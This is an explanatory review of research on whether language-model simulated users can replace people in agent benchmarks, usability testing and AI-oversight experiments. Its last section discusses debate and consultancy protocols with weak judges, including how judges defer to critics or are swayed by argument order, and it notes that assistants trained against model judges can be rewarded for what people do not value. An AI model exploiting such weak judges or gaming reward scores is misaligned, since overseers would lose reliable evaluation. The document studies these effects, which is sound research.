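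| Success with simulated customers | Success with people | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30.8% | 30.8 points |
| 60% | 39.0% | 21.0 points |

With equal weights, the calibration error for these two levels is 0.5 × 30.8 + 0.5 × 21.0 = 25.9 points. The average success rates differ by only 4.9 points (30.0% in the simulation and 34.9% with people), because the simulated rate is too low at one level and too high at the other. Over all six levels, the calibration error is 15.1 points.

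The American participants were either white speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with the first group and 39.4% with the second, and the gap remained after the researchers controlled for age, education and experience with AI. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was about 19 points, though only 22 of them spoke AAVE. With AAVE speakers, the agent more often chose the right action but got its details wrong. The groups differ in both race and dialect, so the study can't separate the effects of the two.

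The calibration error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for AAVE speakers. Much of this gap arises because the same simulated success rate, 50.0%, serves as the prediction for both groups, whose real success rates differ. The calibration error can't be smaller than the difference between the simulated and real averages, which is 0.6 points for Standard American English speakers and 10.6 for AAVE speakers. A company that tested only with simulated customers would not have learned that its agent served one group worse.

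Among participants aged 18 to 34, success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria ranged from 43.5% to 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant. The simulation predicted results for Indian participants as poorly as for young AAVE speakers, with a calibration error of 18.9 points for each.

### How much of the pattern is chance?

Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated customers make the hardest tasks look too hard and moderately difficult ones too easy. However, they sorted the tasks by running each one five times with simulated customers, then used the same runs to calculate the simulated success rates. Some tasks will have landed in the 0% level because the agent failed all five runs through bad luck. An agent that passes a task 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing it five times in a row. If the researchers reran the tasks in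 that level, the average success rate would probably rise even with the same simulated customer. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be less extreme the next time.

We can estimate the size of this effect from published results. The code page for Sierra's *tau bench* lists how often a GPT-4o agent passed a shop task in a single try (60.4%), in both of two tries (49.1%), in all three (43.0%) and in all four (38.3%). If every task were equally hard, the agent would pass both of two tries only about 36% of the time. The actual figure is much higher because the agent passes some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever.

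A beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities, can describe how the success rate varies from task to task. Fitted to the first two figures, it predicts 43.1% and 39.2% for the other two, which is close to the real results. It also predicts what would happen in new runs:

| Successes in the sorting runs | Expected success in new simulated runs | Success with American participants |
|---|---|---|
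| 0 of 5 | 9% | 30.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 39.0% |

Regression to the mean therefore explains about 9 of the 30.8 points at the lowest level and none of the 21 points at the 60% level. Correcting for it would reduce the calibration error for the two levels together from 25.9 to about 21 points. Most of the disagreement remains, but each level has only three tasks, so one or two unusual tasks could account for much of it.

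Chance matters more for another of the study's results, which Seshadri and colleagues took as a sign that the difficulty estimates depend on the prompt. When they told the simulated customer to be less polite, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level of difficulty, but the same beta distribution predicts that about 10 would move if they repeated the five runs with the old prompt.

The underestimate on the hardest tasks could also come from a lack of variety. A simulated customer who misreads an instruction may well misread it in every run, while some people will read it correctly. The simulated patients in the Oxford trial of medical chatbots also lacked variety. A lack of variety doesn't explain the 60% level, where people did worse than their average of 45.2%. People seem to have found those tasks hard for reasons that didn't affect the simulated customer.

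### Is the simulated customer too easy?

Zhou, Sun and colleagues ran their customer-service experiment on all of τ-bench, with 451 Americans as the customers and GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Most general-purpose models were easier to serve than people when they played the customer, which the researchers call an "easy mode". With some of these models, the agent's success rate reached 77.8%.

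The two studies conflict less than they seem. The simulation in the first study was also too optimistic on average, by 4.8 points, and too pessimistic mainly on the hardest tasks. The "easy mode" finding is based on overall success rates, which wouldn't reveal an underestimate limited to those tasks.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues also calculated calibration errors, but they sorted tasks into levels by average success across all 31 simulated customers, so bad luck with one customer had little effect on where a task was placed. By this measure, some models predicted the agent's success rates about as well as another group of people did. The calibration error was 8.1 points between different groups of people, 8.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 9.6 for GPT-4o, but 17.2 for GPT-5.1.

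The human results depend on how seriously participants take the role. Zhou, Sun and colleagues used GPT-5 to screen the human conversations and kept only those in which the participant had followed the instructions and answered the survey carefully. This probably raised the 63.6%. In the other study, the researchers read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated users. Real customers also misunderstand and forget things, but some of these errors may come from participants who were only pretending to want a new keyboard and skimmed the instructions.

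Simulated customers tend to give information earlier than people do, but with an agent as capable as GPT-5.5, this probably isn't the main reason for the agent's higher success rates with them. People told the agent their details in fragments, often only when asked, while simulated customers tended to supply them in full sentences. Jain and Sandhu found that simulated customers often ignored an instruction to wait until the agent asked. When this happened, the agent's pass rate was about 4 points lower on average, though the direction of the effect varied. In successful conversations, the agent made about one fewer tool call when it got information early. Early information might matter more with a weaker agent that doesn't know what to ask.

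### Ratings and the User-Sim Index

Participants' judgments often differ from the result of the database check. After each conversation, Zhou, Sun and colleagues asked participants whether the agent had completed the task and how good the service was. Participants considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check. In 33% of those that passed, they said the agent had failed or only partly succeeded. Some of the disagreement comes from faults in the benchmark. Princeton's *Benchmark* page lists known faults in the grading or instructions of 24 of the 50 airline tasks.

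Simulated users rate AI assistants too generously on some questions, which limits their use in supplying missing user opinions. When GPT-5.1 and people rated the same conversations, GPT-5.1 scored the agent 1.11 steps higher on whether it seemed human (no, partially or yes) and 0.83 steps higher on a five-option scale of whether the customer would use it again. GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

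Generous ratings could still rank assistants correctly, but the participants used only one agent, so the results can't show whether GPT-5.1's would.

The User-Sim Index combines these ratings with other measures of how closely a simulated user resembles people. It is the average of six scores out of 100:

- Communication style covers features such as politeness and the length of messages.
- Information pattern covers how much the user reveals and how early.
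- Clarification covers questions and expressions of doubt or certainty.
- Error reaction covers frustration, accusations and changes of approach.
- Outcome calibration is 100 minus the calibration error in points.
- Evaluation is 100 minus the average difference in ratings, as a percentage of the scale.

The first four scores compare how often people and simulated users do something. If the rates are H and M, the similarity is

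100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% of people's, for a similarity of 48. It used three words or fewer in 1.0% of its messages, compared with 29.0% of people's, for a similarity of 7.

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the best overall score of the simulated users, 76.0 against 92.7 for people. It was close to people in its reactions to errors (87.6 against 93.5) but far from them in communication style (45.1 against 87.4) and ratings (74.3 against 97.4). A company that only needs success rates might reasonably prefer a model with a lower overall score but a smaller calibration error, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60.3).

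A simulated user can also score well despite serious faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues built ten faults into simulated users, such as approving broken work or favouring one agent, and checked which sets of measures detected them. The measures adapted from the User-Sim Index study detected none of the ten, and three other sets detected five or six. The researchers' own set detected all ten, but they had designed both the faults and that set.

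More realistic instructions didn't solve the problem either. Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, its polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%. But its uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human rate of 6%. Its index also fell, from 70.9 to 64.6.

### Why a better assistant can be a worse user

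Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flipping the Dialogue* that training a model to be a better assistant can make it a worse simulated user, because developers train assistants to give complete, well-organised answers and to go along with what the other person wants. Real users, by contrast, write short, incomplete messages, insist on what they came for and leave when they have it.

In one of their tests, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. When GPT-4o played the user, it stayed in that role only 39% of the time and otherwise tried to answer its own question. The less capable GPT-4o-mini stayed in the role 80% of the time.

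Later results support a weaker version of the claim, that greater ability as an assistant doesn't guarantee a better simulated user. On the User-Sim Index, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and the far more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. But OpenAI's models improved from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 to 73.5 for GPT-5.1, so more capable assistants aren't always worse at simulating users. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) found that GPT-5 was not much better at imitating users than a model with only 8 billion parameters.

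Naous and colleagues built a model specifically to play the user, UserLM-8b, in three steps:

1. Take about 344,000 real conversations between people and ChatGPT.
2. Have GPT-4o summarise what each user wanted, leaving out the details.
3. Train a model that has had no assistant training to write the user's next message from the summary and the conversation so far, or to end the conversation.

UserLM-8b kept to the user's role 94% of the time and was much better than GPT-4o at ending conversations at the point where real users had ended them. In a test on maths and programming tasks, GPT-4o as the assistant scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did.

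The researchers see the lower score as more realistic, but no people did these tasks for comparison. UserLM-8b conveyed about 76% of the information the assistant needed, while GPT-4o conveyed about 85% in the same role. UserLM-8b also invented demands, such as a particular name for a function. An assistant that followed one of these demands could fail the task's original test, so some of the drop may come from the simulated user's mistakes.

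UserLM-8b scored 62.0 on the User-Sim Index, below many ordinary assistants. It sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. It put nearly twice as many account numbers and similar details into each message as people did, and expressed certainty in 10.6% of its messages, compared with 1.0% for people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues think agents had low success rates with such specialised models because the models have difficulty following the instructions for a complex role.

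UserLM-8b's training probably contributed to this. The model learned from general chats and brief summaries of what users wanted, while a τ-bench customer has to follow precise instructions about orders, preferences and second choices. It is also small, and Naous and colleagues had to add rules to limit faulty messages in their own maths and programming tests.

Even smaller models can simulate people well when trained on more suitable records. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models on 87,677 real technical-support chats. In blind comparisons, 16 volunteers judged conversations from a model with half a billion parameters to be almost as realistic as real ones. They judged those from GPT-4o-mini the least realistic. A trained classifier could still distinguish the small model's conversations from real ones 97.7% of the time.

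### Assistants trained with simulated users

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence. The researchers trained copies of a small assistant with different simulated users, then had people use those assistants. One simulated user was an ordinary language model prompted to play a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on real users' messages, much like UserLM-8b. In both cases, language models scored the conversations, and the scores served as the training reward.

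In the test with people, 283 participants worked on a blog post, a story or a personal statement. In each of at least five turns, they saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose the one they preferred. The table shows the judges' scores, out of 100, next to the people's choices.

| Assistant | Score with the prompted user | Score with the fine-tuned user | Preferred to the untrained assistant by people |
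|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | |
| Trained with the prompted user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the prompted user raised the assistant's score by 20 points, but people liked it no better than before. Testing with the prompted user also gave the two trained assistants nearly equal scores, 88.5 and 88.7, although people preferred the one trained with the fine-tuned user 57.3% of the time.

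Conversations with the fine-tuned user revealed the difference between the trained assistants. But in these conversations, the assistant trained with the prompted user still scored 12 points above the untrained one, even though people didn't notice an improvement. The judges may be part of the cause, because training rewards an assistant for whatever they score highly, including things people don't care about.

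Suh and colleagues also tried to improve the prompted user, and compared the resulting assistants on an automated benchmark built from real chats. The assistant trained with the basic prompted user beat the untrained one 55.4% of the time. Giving the prompted user random personas, such as an impatient person who wants short answers, raised the win rate to 61.3%, but training with the fine-tuned user raised it to 68.4%. Using larger models for the fine-tuned user improved the win rate further, to 75.0% with the largest, but using them for the prompted user made no clear difference.

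These results support training simulated users on human records, at least for writing help. However, the assistant had only 3 billion parameters, and a more capable one might gain less. In mathematics and programming, the benchmark showed no significant difference between assistants trained with the basic prompted user and those trained with the fine-tuned one.

### What the studies can tell us about skill

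None of these studies gave simulated users a set level of competence and compared them with people at that level. Seshadri and colleagues asked participants about their education and experience with AI, but used the answers only as controls when comparing other groups. Zhou, Sun and colleagues mention expertise as one way real users differ from their participants.

τ-bench would also hide many of the effects of skill. Its instructions tell customers what they want, which details matter and what to accept as a second choice. Someone who has never used a spreadsheet may not know that the task requires a formula, let alone how to describe the one they need. A simulated beginner who did well with τ-bench's instructions could therefore still be a poor substitute for people who have to work out what to ask.

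The dialect results suggest that a single simulated success rate can be right for beginners and experts taken together but wrong for each group. To check a simulator with a skill setting, the spreadsheet company would need to have beginners and experts do the same tasks and calculate the calibration error for each group. It should use one set of simulated runs to sort the tasks and compare a second set with the real users' results, so that regression to the mean doesn't add to the error.

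Describing a group in the prompt may not be enough to simulate it. Seshadri and colleagues gave simulated customers a typical name and a home city from India, Kenya or Nigeria. Calibration error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants, rose by 8.6 for Kenyans and hardly changed for Nigerians, though chance differences between runs probably contributed.

UserLM-8b has no skill setting either, although it was trained on real conversations from a broad mix of chatbot users. Naous and colleagues suggest training it further on particular groups of users. To do this by skill level, the company would need conversations from users whose skill it had measured. For technical fields such as law and science, Naous and colleagues still recommend working with real experts.

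## Can simulated users find the problems that trip real ones?

From a success rate, the spreadsheet company can learn how often beginners fail with its assistant, but not what to change. To learn that, companies run usability tests, in which a researcher gives people tasks, asks them to think aloud, and notes where they hesitate, take a wrong turn or give up. The result is a list of problems, such as a button that people overlook or a label they misread. A simulated user is useful in such a test only if it has trouble in the same places as real users.

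### Why more simulated users may not help

In 1993, Nielsen and Landauer published a formula for how many of an interface's problems a usability test will find:

P = 1 − (1 − L)^n

Here n is the number of participants, L is the average share of the problems that one participant finds, and P is the share that the group finds. With L = 0.31, each participant misses 69% of the problems on average. A group of five misses 0.69^5, or about 16%, and so finds about 84%.

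The formula assumes that every problem is equally easy to find. Suppose instead that half of the problems are invisible to a simulated user, and that each run has a 0.62 chance of finding each of the others. The average L is still 0.31, but the results soon differ:

| Number of users | All problems equally easy to find | Half of the problems invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% |
| 3 | 67% | 47% |
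| 5 | 84% | just under 50% |
| 20 | over 99% | 50% |

The company couldn't tell from the simulation that problems were missing, because after five runs hardly any new ones would turn up and the list would look almost complete. Some problems are harder than others for people to find too, so five people may find fewer than 84%. But if the company recruits from its actual users, any problem that trips those users has some chance of tripping a participant, and further participants will keep adding to the list.

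Sharma, Phatak and colleagues, in *AI Personas for UX Research in Large Scale Retail*, argue that the formula also applies to simulated users. The Walmart team asked 5 personas for Canada and 11 for Mexico about a "Quick Add with AI" button and compared their answers with those of 150 people. Both groups worried that the button would add the wrong brand, and both confused it with ordinary search. This agreement on broad themes doesn't test the formula. A test would need to count the separate problems that each persona found. The personas also sometimes assumed an understanding of the button that people lacked, which could cause them to miss some problems.

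### What happens in a simulated usability test

*UXAGENT* (2025) describes an open-source system that sends simulated users to a website. A test works as follows:

1. The researcher supplies one example persona and the desired mix of people, such as 10% on low incomes. A language model writes the other personas.
2. Each persona gets a goal and a web browser. A fast process reads the page, updates a plan and chooses an action, such as clicking, typing, going back or leaving. A slower process reflects on the session and adds the kind of stray thoughts that people have.
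3. The system records every action, the reasoning behind it and the outcome.
4. The researcher replays the session and can interview the simulated user in a chat.

In a trial, 60 simulated users tried to buy a jacket from a test shop, and 45 did. Five usability researchers studied the records and rated the data, on average, 3.0 out of 5 for realism and 3.4 for helpfulness. One noticed that the study counted actions without recording their type, and suggested a fix. Another started comparing the purchases of simulated users named Jake with those of the others, although the names were random.

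The trial suggests that such records can help researchers improve a study. It didn't compare the simulated users with real shoppers, so it can't show whether they would have trouble in the same places.

The system's design also makes some problems hard to find. The simulated user reads a text version of the page, without images or layout, and is instructed to note every detail, so it is unlikely to overlook a small grey button. Its planning instructions include choosing a size before adding a product to the basket and trying different words when a search fails. If real shoppers often forget to choose a size, this simulated user probably won't reveal that problem.

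### Users who don't get lost

*Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough* (Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh, 2025) compared people and models on cognitive walkthroughs, in which evaluators work through tasks screen by screen and explain each choice. Five people tested a language-learning app and five others tested a travel-booking app. GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did the same tasks, for a total of eight runs per app across the two models.

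| | People | GPT-4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 88.2% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Average steps in completed tasks | 10.4 | 7.6 | 7.5 |

The people identified 10 points where a user might go wrong, and the 16 model runs identified 3 in total. If each run had a 31% chance of finding a given problem (L = 0.31), eight runs per app should have found about 95% of the problems. The models may have been unable to find certain kinds of problems, or each run may just have had a very small chance of finding any given problem.

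People who were unsure what to do tended to explore, while the models weighed the options and chose the most likely one. One woman looking for a podcast, for example, tried the "live" section, then "review", then "explore". In another task, a participant and a model both saw two sections that might contain a lesson about food and drink. The participant said she wasn't sure what to do, while the model picked one without mentioning any confusion. People also misremembered where they had seen things, but the models had a complete record of the screens they had visited.

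Some of this competence came from the prompts. In early versions, the simulated user wandered almost at random or got stuck in loops. Zhong and colleagues told it to list the plausible next steps and rate each one, and added a warning when it repeated itself. These changes made the walkthroughs usable, but they also suppressed the behaviour a usability test looks for. Arends, Winkelmann and colleagues, in *Towards Realistic Artificial User-Guided Usability Test Executions Using GenAI*, report a similar tension in their own system between reaching the goal and playing the persona.

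This matters most for simulated beginners, because getting lost is part of being a beginner. A simulated beginner that pushes past a confusing screen shows competence leakage, even if it never states a fact it shouldn't know. Adding random wrong turns wouldn't help, because they would happen as often on clear screens as on confusing ones. It might work better to limit what the simulated user remembers of earlier screens, as Balog and Bakken did with reading passages. The gap between simulated and real users could also be wider for beginners than in this study, because most of the ten participants used similar apps at least twice a month.

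### Asking where people would struggle

A model that doesn't get lost may still be able to predict where people would. In a second experiment, Zhong and colleagues had the models go through the same apps and rate how confusing each screen was. The odds that people had struggled with a screen were 2.2 to 7.5 times as high if the model rated it confusing. At an odds ratio of 5.5, if people struggle with 10% of the screens that the model rates as clear, they struggle with about 38% of those it flags. Researchers could use these ratings to decide which screens to check first, though many of the flags would be false alarms.

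When the models saw the screens one at a time, without the context of the walkthrough, the odds ratios fell to between 1.3 and 2.2, and only two of the six runs gave a statistically significant result.

Models also do well as expert inspectors. *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (2025) had a model check two apps against general design principles. The model found 73% and 77% of the usability issues, while five human experts together found 57% and 63%. By Nielsen and Landauer's formula, L, the share of issues a single evaluator finds, was only about 0.16 to 0.18 for these experts, so five evaluators are not always enough. However, the study compared the model with experts rather than users, and an issue that an expert notices may never trouble a user.

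### The less popular clicks

A first-click test shows people a picture of a screen and records where they would click first to complete a task. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *What Would GPT Click*, collected 12 such tests from companies' real projects, with 3,431 participants and 45 tasks, and had GPT-4.1 simulate the participants. The most popular target was the same for the model and for people in 71% of tasks. But the model's clicks covered an average of 5.4 targets per task, compared with 9.0 for people, and did not reproduce the clicks of people who had misread a label.

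The simulation might therefore help a company predict where most people will click. But many usability problems show up in the less popular clicks, which the simulation reproduced badly. Neither adding personas nor switching to a newer model, GPT-5.2, made a meaningful difference.

*Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026), by the same researchers, covers 29 tests in which people chose the design they preferred, with 2,073 people and 78 tasks in total. GPT-4.1's choice matched people's favourite in 53% of tasks and GPT-5.2's in 65%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Guessing would have matched half the time if every task had offered only two designs. Even a second group of people would not be expected to match the first in every task, because the tests averaged only about 70 participants each.

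In these preference tests, GPT-4.1's choices were more evenly divided than people's, but its clicks had been less varied than theirs. A company therefore can't correct such simulations just by making them more random. All three researchers are affiliated with UXtweak, whose research platform supplied the tests, so they have a commercial interest in the subject, as Walmart's researchers have in their own tool.

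### Simulated customers and an AI shopping assistant

In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) had forty people each do two shopping tasks with Rufus, Amazon's AI shopping assistant. They then used UXAgent to build a digital twin to simulate each person, and had the twins repeat the tasks.

The twins' conversations were about as long as people's, and the twins predicted well whether each person would buy something. Their F1 score, which penalises both missed purchases and wrongly predicted ones, was 0.9 out of 1. That score is hard to interpret without knowing what share of people bought something. If 82% did, a model that predicted a purchase every time would also score 0.9.

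The twins took very different paths to a purchase than the people they modeled. The similarity between their action sequences was below 0.2, and only about 2% of twins chose the same product as their person. Some of that difference is expected in a shop with many similar products. But if a usability problem appears only after a particular question to the assistant, a twin that takes another path may never encounter it.

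The twins' ratings of the assistant's relevance and coherence were close to people's. But the twins tended to report lower satisfaction than people, unlike the generous simulated customers in the τ-bench study, so a company can't assume that simulated ratings will always be too high.

So far, few studies have directly tested simulated users in usability research. In *A Review of Experiments with Synthetic Users*, Lewis and Sauro found 12 peer-reviewed papers on simulated participants in usability and neighbouring fields, and counted 9 encouraging findings and 14 discouraging ones. Eleven of the papers were about psychology, surveys or social research, and none was a quantitative usability study.

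In the one usability paper, by Kapania and colleagues, 19 researchers repeated one of their recent interview projects with GPT-4-Turbo in place of the participants. They were surprised at first by how similar the stories were, but over several turns they found that the answers lacked depth and context. All 12 papers used models that are now old, so the count is weak evidence of what the best current models can do.

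### What early screening is worth

Defenders of simulated users mostly recommend them for early work. Sharma and colleagues estimate that Walmart could save over 90% of what it spends on outside research, but still want people to validate the results. Maiorano (2026), in *Proxy-Validated LLM UX Micro-Simulations*, argues for using simulated users at new companies that have no real users to test. Maiorano compared the types of problem that simulated users reported with those in public app reviews and support messages, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). The overlap with reviews of Gojek, an Indonesian app, was 0.128, and the overlap estimates changed a lot when Maiorano resampled the data. Maiorano doesn't claim that the simulation matches human behaviour.

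The case for using simulated users to rehearse a study is stronger, because they can expose a broken link, an unclear task or a missing measurement without behaving much like people. *UXAGENT* points out that researchers may get only one chance to test with people who are hard to recruit, such as older adults. A rehearsal could help researchers fix such flaws before they use that chance.

Simulated users can help find problems in a product before people test it. If a capable model can't find a setting, many beginners probably won't either, though the company should check that the model didn't fail for a technical reason, such as misreading the page. A model's success is only weak evidence that beginners will succeed.

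In the earlier example, suppose simulated users find half of the problems and the company fixes them. If five people then find 84% of the rest, the company finds about 92% in total. Without the simulation, seven people would find about 93%, so the simulation would save the company about two participants. Zhong and colleagues paid participants $25 each for sessions of just under an hour. The simulation would be more useful when participants are scarce, or when an obvious problem would stop people from reaching later ones. If the company skipped the five people because it had run the simulation, it would find only 50% of the problems.

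False alarms reduce the saving, because someone has to read the reports and decide what to fix. Useful findings are often hard to spot in unstructured records from simulated users, so *UXCascade* (Holter, Koh and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for organising those records.

Measuring what happens after the fixes would give better evidence. *UXBench* (2026) does this for AI-written usability reports, scoring models by whether acting on their reports measurably improves the interface. The spreadsheet company could run a similar test by randomly dividing a set of features into two groups. It would screen the first group with simulated users before a small human test. For the second, it would skip the simulation and spend the same money and staff time on a larger human test. After fixing the problems found in each group, it would give both groups of features to new, real beginners and compare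 how many got stuck.

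## Can simulated overseers replace human judges of AI?

A beginner who accepts a wrong formula from a spreadsheet assistant, unlike one who gets stuck, may never realize that something has gone wrong, so developers also need to know how well people judge an AI system's answers. Much of the relevant research is in scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Experiments in this field often use a language model as the overseer.

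### Why researchers use weaker models as judges

An oversight experiment needs a judge who is less able than the AI system being judged, because people will be in that position with future systems. It also needs many judgements, especially if they serve as the reward in training. A small language model meets both needs cheaply. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues add that researchers can widen or narrow the gap in ability by changing the size of the judge model, which they can't do with people (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024).

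In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, on the premise that refuting a lie is easier than lying convincingly. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for a single answer. They typically assign that answer, which is wrong half the time.

Early studies with model judges gave mixed results. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found much less benefit when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

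*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for why debate helps in some cases and not others. In its version of debate, one model proposes an answer to a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges. Compared with consultancy, debate clearly improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models and made no clear difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings with no clear difference, judges did far less checking once they had the critic's opinion, and treated that opinion as evidence in itself.

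Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. But if the explanation is right, the result of a debate experiment depends heavily on which model is the judge. Researchers would have to test human judges to learn which of these models they resemble.

### The same task for people and models

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested both people and weaker AI models as judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about developments such as supersonic aircraft and 3D-printed organs. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement, in three rounds of up to 100 words. The judges chose a statement before and after the debate. Across all the experiments, people made 507 judgements and models made more than 75,000.

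The main human result is that the accuracy of 92 people rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. They began below 50% partly because about half of them held a false general belief about the topic, for instance that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Of the 54 people who were wrong before the debate, 19 switched to the right answer, while 4 of the 38 who were right switched to the wrong one. If the debate had only made people guess again, the two groups would have switched at similar rates.

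Another 80 people took part in consultancy. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. The nine-point difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy could be due to chance in groups this small.

The table compares people with five commercial models that were not told what to believe. Its last two columns, calculated from the published results, show how often judges changed wrong answers to right ones and right answers to wrong ones.

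| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 35% | 11% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 43% | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 43% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 63% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 30% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 18% | 10% |

All five models started out far more accurate than the people they might replace. A judge who is already right 85% of the time can gain at most 15 points, which is less than people gained, so comparing gains in points makes the models look worse than they were. GPT-5.2 corrected a larger share of its mistakes than people did and kept almost all of its right answers. These shares are rough because each model had only 14 to 30 wrong answers to correct, but they don't support the title's claim for every model. The claim fits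 Claude Sonnet 4 better, though its drop in accuracy was not statistically significant.

Three small open models began at 68% to 74% accuracy and fell to between 48% and 63%, so limited room for improvement doesn't explain their results. The order of the arguments caused many of their errors. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. Carro and colleagues found no such effect in Claude Sonnet 4.

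GPT-5.2 is a poor stand-in for people who don't know the subject, though it may be an excellent judge of these debates. Testing whether debate helps such people requires a judge that starts out equally uninformed.

### Giving the models false beliefs

Carro and colleagues tried to simulate human judges by instructing models to hold either the true or the false general belief about each topic. With false beliefs, the five commercial models' scores started at 4% to 18% and ended at 6% to 27%. People who held the false beliefs went from 20.0% to 44.4%. The models had more room to improve than people did, but none gained as much and two got worse, so high starting scores can't fully explain why models improve less than people.

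The models' results suggest that an instructed belief works differently from a real mistake. GPT-5.2 corrected 43% of its mistakes without instructions, but only 4% when it had been told to hold a false belief. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 63% and 21%. The instructions asked the models to answer from the assigned perspective but also to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that these requests may conflict. A model that stayed wrong may have been following the first instruction.

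The models also followed their instructed beliefs more strictly than people followed their real ones. Before the debate, their answers to the specific questions agreed with their general belief 87% of the time, compared with 67% for people. Simulated novices usually know too much, but these models were more consistently mistaken than people.

Confidence was also a better guide to accuracy in people than in models with false beliefs. When people were at least 75% confident after a debate, they were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% overall. The models tended to be less confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. A company that used these models to test a rule of accepting only confident verdicts could conclude that the rule does harm, even though it would help with human judges.

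### Matching each judge to a person

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, gave model judges more detailed identities. They first had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19, half with mainstream views of the disease and half with sceptical ones. Debate raised people's accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy in consultancy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. They then gave GPT-4o these people's age, gender, education, location, politics and COVID-19 beliefs and had it judge the same claims.

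With these personas, GPT-4o judged 78.5% of debates correctly when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't. Without a persona, it judged 69.8% correctly, almost the same as people. Rahman and colleagues see the higher accuracy with personas as a reason to use such judges to supervise advanced AI. But it is a fault in a stand-in for human judges, because a model given a person's beliefs should make the same mistakes as that person.

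Comparing verdicts on individual claims is more informative than comparing averages. After debates, GPT-4o agreed with the human judge on 67.9% of claims without a persona and 66.1% with one. Some of this agreement arises because both are usually right. If one judge is right 70.1% of the time, another is right 69.8% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on about 58% of claims. The persona judges were more accurate, so their expected agreement is higher, at about 61%. Personas therefore roughly halved the agreement beyond this baseline, from 10 percentage points to 5. How much better a stand-in could do depends on how often human judges agree with each other.

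Personas helped in consultancy, where agreement rose from 52.2% to 64.7%. The models also ranked the two methods correctly, since every type of judge was more accurate after debate than after consultancy. The difference was 10 points for people but 19 for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model without a persona. However, Carro and colleagues found almost no difference between the methods with Claude Sonnet 4.

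### When do people accept an answer without checking?

Users of a spreadsheet assistant usually decide whether to accept an answer or look it up, and few will ever watch a debate. In the 2025 study Rel-A.I., Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues asked 50 people to make this choice after showing them the beginning of an AI system's answer, worded to convey more or less certainty. The questions covered five subjects, including law and college mathematics.

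In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) repeated the study with simulated users. In their most careful version, they calculated how likely each of four models was to choose each option, and reversed the order of the options to cancel out any preference for the first. Mistral Small's results were closest to people's. The table shows its results averaged over the five subjects.

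| Wording of the answer | People who relied on it | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 87% | 43% |
| Moderately sure | 54% | 33% |
| Unsure | 9% | 11% |

A company that used this simulation would have badly underestimated how often people accept a confident answer, which is when they are most likely to miss an error. Mistral Small's rate differed from the human rate by an average of 22.5 points across all 15 combinations of subject and wording.

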